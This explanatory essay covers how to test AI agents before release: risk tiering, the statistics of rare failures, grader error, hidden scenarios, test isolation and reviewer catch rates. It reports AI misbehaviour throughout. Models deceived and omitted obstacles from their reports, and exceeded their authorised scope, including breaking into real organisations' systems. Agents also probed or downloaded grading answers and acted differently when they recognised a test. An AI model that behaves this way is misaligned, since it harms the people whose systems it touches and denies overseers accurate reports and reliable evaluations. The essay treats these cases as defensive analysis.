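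The model was also worse at following instructions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used external tools when doing so was unsafe. However, it had improved at persisting with difficult tasks. These results may be connected, because an agent that keeps trying can finish more work but has more opportunities to bypass a restriction. The model might have looked like a clear improvement if OpenAI had judged it only by completed tasks.

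The news reports contain no failure rates, numbers of runs or pass marks, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. It is also unclear why OpenAI shelved it after releasing GPT-5.6 Sol with similar known problems. Astra may have performed worse, or OpenAI may have raised its standards after July, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

OpenAI planned to keep the same underlying model, look for the cause and train the model further, rewarding the right behaviour. On 17 November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section called "Blocker Deception". According to OpenAI's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model scored similarly to GPT-6 Astra on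 most tests of whether it behaves as intended. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

The successor therefore still regressed in one of the two areas that had led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. It may have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra, but the summary compares it only with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that the successor was easier to talk out of its safety rules, and adjusted which risky requests it refuses.

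### Which misses would tiering have prevented?

These cases involve four kinds of miss, and some cases involve more than one.

| Kind of miss | Examples | Would tiering have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing scenario:** nobody tests for the harmful behaviour | Flattery by GPT-4o | Yes, if someone had listed the harm |
| **Insensitive test:** the tests cover the work but don't detect the loss | Claude Code's word limit, GPT-4o's A/B test | Only with better measures, or more runs for common work |
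| **Untested configuration:** real users work under different conditions | Resumed Claude Code sessions | Not by itself |
| **Overruled warning:** developers see a problem and release anyway | Medium reasoning effort, GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, for serious harm, if the floor is fixed in advance |

OpenAI already had a rough form of tiering in 2025. Its safety tests could block a release, while it used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, although it had been discussing the risk for some time. Reviewers who started from possible harm might have put sycophancy in a high tier because it could lead to bad advice for distressed users, but a team that thought of flattery as a matter of tone, as some of OpenAI's testers did, would have put it in a low one.

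A test built from one incident can miss related failures. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. These attacks tamper with software that other people install. The two tests differ too much to compare their rates, but GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test didn't mean that it had stopped overstepping elsewhere.

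Tiering could have made the 3% drop from Claude Code's word limit harder to catch. Developers can usually undo a bad code edit, so ordinary coding would probably belong in a low tier, where the shop's change table calls for only a quick check after a prompt edit. A check of a few dozen runs would be very unlikely to reveal a drop that small. But coding is most of what the agent does, so a plan that adds runs for frequently used tasks would have tested it more heavily.

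Tests run in fresh sessions would not have caught the caching bug, however many times they were repeated. For high-risk actions, the shop should therefore vary the conditions as well as the requests. For example, a test could have a customer ask for a refund, leave the chat open overnight and return with a question, then check whether the agent still accounts for the refund it has already sent. If employees can switch on a mode with wider access, that mode needs its own tests even if few people use it.

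Fixed floors are most useful where people might otherwise overrule a warning. Before testing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could have set a maximum rate of unapproved deletions in full-access mode and agreed to withhold that mode if the model exceeded it. Fixed floors are less suited to a reduction in reasoning effort, because a small loss of quality can be acceptable in exchange for speed, and a fixed rule would block some good changes. Even a strict floor's effectiveness depends on who can waive it. At the shop, the team waiting to release the new version shouldn't have that power, and whoever does waive the floor should have to record the reason before the release.

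## What can repeated testing not show?

A floor protects the shop only if tests can show whether the agent meets it, and some floors are too strict to test. Suppose a bank's agent makes a million wire transfers a year, and the bank can accept one misdirected transfer a year. The bank needs about three million clean runs to rule out a higher rate, by the zero-failure formula. Those runs would cost $15 million to $45 million at Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 for a complex run, and the bank would need another three million runs for a new model.

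### Why rare failures escape tests

Aviation engineers faced this problem too. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a flight system allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. A system exactly at that limit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for a single failure, which would be too little evidence for a confident estimate of the failure rate.

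Testing reveals the faults that cause frequent failures first, so repairing each fault it finds still leaves those that rarely cause failures. One experimental program that Butler and Finelli analysed failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

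Littlewood and Strigini (1993) conclude in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, if nothing else is known about a program that has run for some period without a failure, it has an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. An agent that passed the shop's 2,995 deletion runs would therefore have about a 50% chance of at least one wrongful deletion in the next 2,995, which is two and a half years' work at 100 a month. Passing the test does make a failure rate above one in 1,000 unlikely, but an agent below that limit can still make a mistake every few years.

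### What else can support a claim?

Developers can often test an agent much faster than it works, which gives it an advantage over a flight system. Butler and Finelli make an exception for such cases. By their figures, a program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input would need only 16 days of testing to reach the aviation target. The shop can likewise run years' worth of deletions in a day or two. Its main constraints are the cost of the runs and the work of judging them, which Butler and Finelli warn can take longer than the runs.

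Developers can also point to their record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a team's last eight releases all met a target, and nothing else is known, the next one has a nine in ten chance of meeting it. A 10% chance of missing the target is high when a failure would be catastrophic. A record is stronger evidence when each release changes little and engineers understand how each part affects the rest. Most of the shop's old evidence still applies after it repairs one line of its payment tool, but very little does after it replaces the model. Even small changes can cause regressions, as changes to Claude Code's harness did.

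Long use provides stronger evidence than any test suite can. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they suggest that some systems could enter service with less stringent requirements, as long as everyone treats this as a decision about acceptable risk. The shop could start with a $50 refund cap and raise it as the agent builds up a clean record. However, that record applies to only one version of the agent, and the shop will probably have changed the model several times before it has observed 2,995 real deletions.

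The most practical response is to design the system so that nobody has to prove such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini note that under British guidelines for nuclear power, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs a lower risk therefore needs a separate safety mechanism. The bank could do the same with wire transfers. If the agent misdirects one transfer in 1,000 and a separate check misses one in 1,000 of those, only one in a million goes astray. The bank could test each claim with about 3,000 runs, so 6,000 runs would replace three million.

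This works only if the check and the agent fail on different transfers. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. If the check misses 10% of the agent's mistakes, one transfer in 10,000 goes wrong, a hundred times the intended rate. A second language model that reads the same misleading invoice could easily make the same mistake. A short program that compares the account number with a list of approved payees is less likely to, and it is easier to analyse. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can calculate a system's reliability accurately only if it has few interacting parts and those parts fail in simple ways.

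In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini say they never proposed a fixed limit on the failure rates that can be demonstrated, although engineers sometimes cite the 1993 argument as proof that nobody can demonstrate a rate below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. They say the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and that cheaper computing has made much longer simulated tests possible. But as the number of runs grows, the main doubt becomes whether the test software and the grader are right.

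### How a small grading error hides a rare failure

A grader can miss a real failure or report one that didn't happen. When real failures are rare, even a grader with a low false-alarm rate can report more false failures than real ones. Suppose the shop runs 10,000 deletion tests and the agent gets 0.1% of them wrong. If the grader catches 90% of the wrong deletions and wrongly fails 1% of the correct ones, it will report about 9 real failures and 100 false ones.

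| | Grader reports a failure | Grader reports a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong deletions | 9 | 1 |
| 9,990 correct deletions | 100 | 9,890 |

The grader reports 109 failures, or 1.1%, which is eleven times the true rate. If a new version made twice as many wrong deletions, the total would rise only to about 118, and chance alone could easily cause a difference of that size.

In principle, developers can correct for the grader's errors. If p is the true failure rate, s is the share of failures the grader catches and f is its false-alarm rate, then:

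reported rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Developers can solve this for p, but the answer is very sensitive to f. If they believe the false-alarm rate is 0.9% when it is 1%, they will estimate the true failure rate at 0.21%, twice its actual value. To estimate f to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to check the grader's verdicts on about 38,000 correct runs.

Reading the 109 reported failures and discarding the false alarms takes much less work than reading every run. But this review would miss the one wrong deletion that the grader passed, which is among the other 9,891 runs. Reading 300 of those at random would give only a 3% chance of finding it.

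Missed failures also weaken a clean result. If the grader misses 30% of wrong deletions at random, the shop needs about 4,280 clean runs instead of 2,995 to support the same claim. More runs don't help if the misses aren't random. For example, a grader that never checks linked accounts will always pass an agent that deletes them.

Developers can measure how often the grader misses failures by giving it failures they created, such as a test database with the wrong account removed. If it catches 299 varied examples in a row, they have reasonable evidence that it misses less than 1% of failures of those kinds. For deletions, a program that compares the database before and after the run should come close to that rate. Model graders may miss more, since AURA-Eval's panel of models sometimes disagreed with people about whether a response was safe.

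Some of this error is hard to avoid because, as Huo and colleagues point out, whether a response is acceptable may depend on who is asking. A strict grader is usually better for high-tier actions, since people can review its false alarms.

### A pass applies to the conditions tested

Even a perfect grader can judge only the runs that developers give it. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure describes a program in one environment, and they knew of no way to convert it into a figure for another. The shop's failure rate can therefore rise when the agent's environment changes, even if nobody changes the agent.

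Suppose the agent gets 0.01% of deletions wrong when one customer uses the account and 1% wrong when a family shares it. If 5% of deletion requests concern shared accounts, the overall failure rate is 0.06%, which is within the shop's limit of 0.1%. If the shop starts promoting family accounts and their share of requests rises to 30%, the failure rate rises to 0.31%, about three times the limit. Developers who record results separately for each kind of account can recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes. But they can't do this if the suite contains no shared accounts, because they won't have a failure rate for them.

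Attackers make an average failure rate even less informative, because they look for cases where the agent fails. Suppose one manipulative message in 1,000 persuades the agent to send an improper refund. An attacker who tries 1,000 different messages has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse or share it. A suite of known attacks shows that the agent resists those attacks, but attackers may also know about them and try others. Limits on repeated attempts and on total daily refunds still help against untested attacks.

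Test suites may give the least coverage to the conditions that vary most. Huo and colleagues cite research finding that only about 7% to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects covered requirements such as security, performance, privacy and resilience. Most of those tests concerned security, so few showed what an agent does when a service is slow or unavailable.

### How tuning spoils a suite

Developers also weaken a suite when they use it to improve the agent. Suppose they try ten versions of a prompt, and each version wrongly deletes one account in 1,000. Each has a 5% chance of passing the 2,995-run test. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 40%. The developers would naturally release a version that passed, because its results would make it look safer than the ones that failed.

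Tuning can also fit the agent to the test scenarios. If the agent confuses two customers with the same name, a developer might tell it to compare their email addresses. It will then pass that scenario, but it may still confuse two accounts that belong to one customer and share an email address. After a year of such repairs, a 100% pass rate might mainly show that the developers have fixed every failure in the scenarios they could see.

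The usual remedy is to keep a second set of scenarios that the prompt writers never see, and to use it only for release decisions. Hsu and colleagues propose an independent benchmark with hidden scenarios that change over time. They also recommend protecting the answers and investigating unusual successes. Gao and colleagues found one reason to do so when an agent they tested twice downloaded the published solution to its task.

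Hidden scenarios also need replacing once the agent has failed them, because developers need the details to repair the fault. A failed scenario should move to the open suite, and someone should write a new hidden one. The shop needs a stable suite of old scenarios to see whether a new version of the agent has got worse, and fresh scenarios to see whether it can handle cases nobody has tuned it for.

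### When a test does real harm

Tests of dangerous actions can be dangerous. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests asked the models to find hidden information in a fictional network. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), the instructions said there was no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company involved in the tests.

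The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed its old tests after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company and the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known the machines were online.

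Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have revealed the problem. *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found unauthorised access in six. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of including none of the six. An automatic alert for any connection to the outside world would have been a better safeguard, because the machines should have had no such connections.

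The main lesson for test environments is that the network has to enforce isolation, whatever instructions are in the prompt. Before each round, someone should try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and confirm the attempt fails. Fictional companies and customers need names and addresses that can't belong to real ones. When an outside company helps run the tests, both sides need to agree who checks the isolation, or each may assume the other has done it.

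The same precautions apply to more ordinary tests. If someone left the shop's live payment password in the test settings, the full refund test could send 1,197 real refunds, worth about $239,000 at $200 each. Risk tiering increases this danger because it tests the most harmful actions the most times. The shop can reduce the danger by using a test password that can't move money, and by checking the live payment system after the first run, before starting the rest.

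A mistake of this kind can also halt testing. Reuters reports that Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first evidence. A developer that relies on such tests to approve releases then has to delay releases or approve them with less evidence.

### Can an agent tell that it is being tested?

Anthropic's incidents also provide some evidence about whether agents behave the same way in tests as in real use. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* reports Anthropic's statement that the models had carried out their test instructions, in most cases wrongly believing that their surroundings were simulated. One of the three models, an internal research model, stopped when it recognized that it had reached a real system. Claude Opus 4.7 did not always stop. In two of its four runs, Kumari reports, it noted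 that the target seemed real but reasoned that it must still be part of the exercise.

The incidents show that current models can look for signs of whether a situation is real and act on their conclusion, and that the conclusion can be wrong. But six runs with three models are not a controlled experiment, and the models differed in more than what they believed. In tests by Gao and colleagues, the agent looked for the grading files or otherwise probed the test in eight of the 18 combinations of agent software and model, which suggests it had at least considered that something was grading it.

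If an agent is more careful when it recognizes a test, extra runs only measure its behaviour in tests more precisely. Suppose an agent gets no deletions wrong when it recognizes a test, but 1% wrong otherwise. If it recognizes 99% of the shop's tests, it will fail only one run in 10,000 on average. It then has a 74% chance of passing the 2,995-run test, although its failure rate in real use is ten times the limit.

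The bias can also make an agent look more dangerous than it is. When a test is obviously an exercise, the agent may believe that no one can get hurt and take risks that it would otherwise avoid.

Developers can make tests harder to recognize by basing them on real requests and removing obvious signs, such as a customer called "Test User". They can also search the transcripts for remarks that the situation might be a test, and report those runs separately. But an agent may notice without mentioning it, so a transcript with no such remark is only weak evidence that the agent didn't notice.

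A better check is to compare the suite with real use on a behavior common enough to measure in both. If the agent attempts a forbidden refund in 0.1% of test runs but in 1% of real conversations, the suite doesn't represent real use. The agent might recognize tests, or real customers might make harder requests. In either case, the shop shouldn't rely on the 0.1% figure.

### When people approve by habit

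If testing can't prove that an agent's mistakes are rare enough, a company may have an employee approve each important action. That employee is then part of the system, and testing the agent alone doesn't measure how well the employee does this job.

Hsu and colleagues rate an agent's autonomy from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every important action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. If the records show that reviewers accept nearly everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would class a T2 agent as T3, whatever its settings. They cite decades of automation research in which people monitoring a competent system became slower and less attentive.

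A better agent can therefore make its reviewer worse at catching mistakes. Suppose the old version proposes a wrong refund in 2% of cases and the reviewer misses one in ten of these, so mistakes affect customers in 0.2% of cases. The new version is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, but the reviewer sees so few mistakes that they start to miss half of them, and the share of cases in which customers are affected rises to 0.25%. The regression suite would show a fourfold improvement in the agent, even though mistakes would affect slightly more customers.

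The response times and override rates that IMDA recommends monitoring give some warning of this. Hsu and colleagues would also check how often reviewers edit proposals and whether the screen shows them exactly what the action will affect. But such records are ambiguous. A reviewer who approves 99% of refunds in four seconds each may be careless, or the refunds may be simple and correct.

Planted errors can test whether reviewers catch wrong proposals. The system occasionally shows a reviewer a plausible but wrong proposal, such as a refund for a different customer's order. It records the reviewer's decision and blocks the action even if the reviewer approves it. The share of planted errors that reviewers reject is their catch rate. Hsu and colleagues recommend this method but give no measured catch rates.

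Suppose the shop plants 40 wrong refunds over several months and its employees reject 24. The catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%. If the agent proposes five wrong refunds a month, about two will reach customers. A manager who assumed that employees catch 95% would expect one every four months.

Planted errors can make reviewers more alert, which is useful but raises the catch rate above what it would be without them. If the errors are too obvious, they show only that reviewers catch obvious errors. The block must also work every time, or the test will send a real refund to the wrong person. The shop should test that block as strictly as the one on deletions and tell its employees that the checks exist.

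If the catch rate is low, more training may not be enough. Hsu and colleagues suggest forcing reviewers to engage when an action has a specific danger, for instance by making them type the customer's name before they approve a refund to a new account. The shop could also ask for fewer approvals, so each one gets more attention. In some cases, software limits may work better. Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent that works without approval may be safer than one that depends on an inattentive person, if software can reliably stop it in a safe state.
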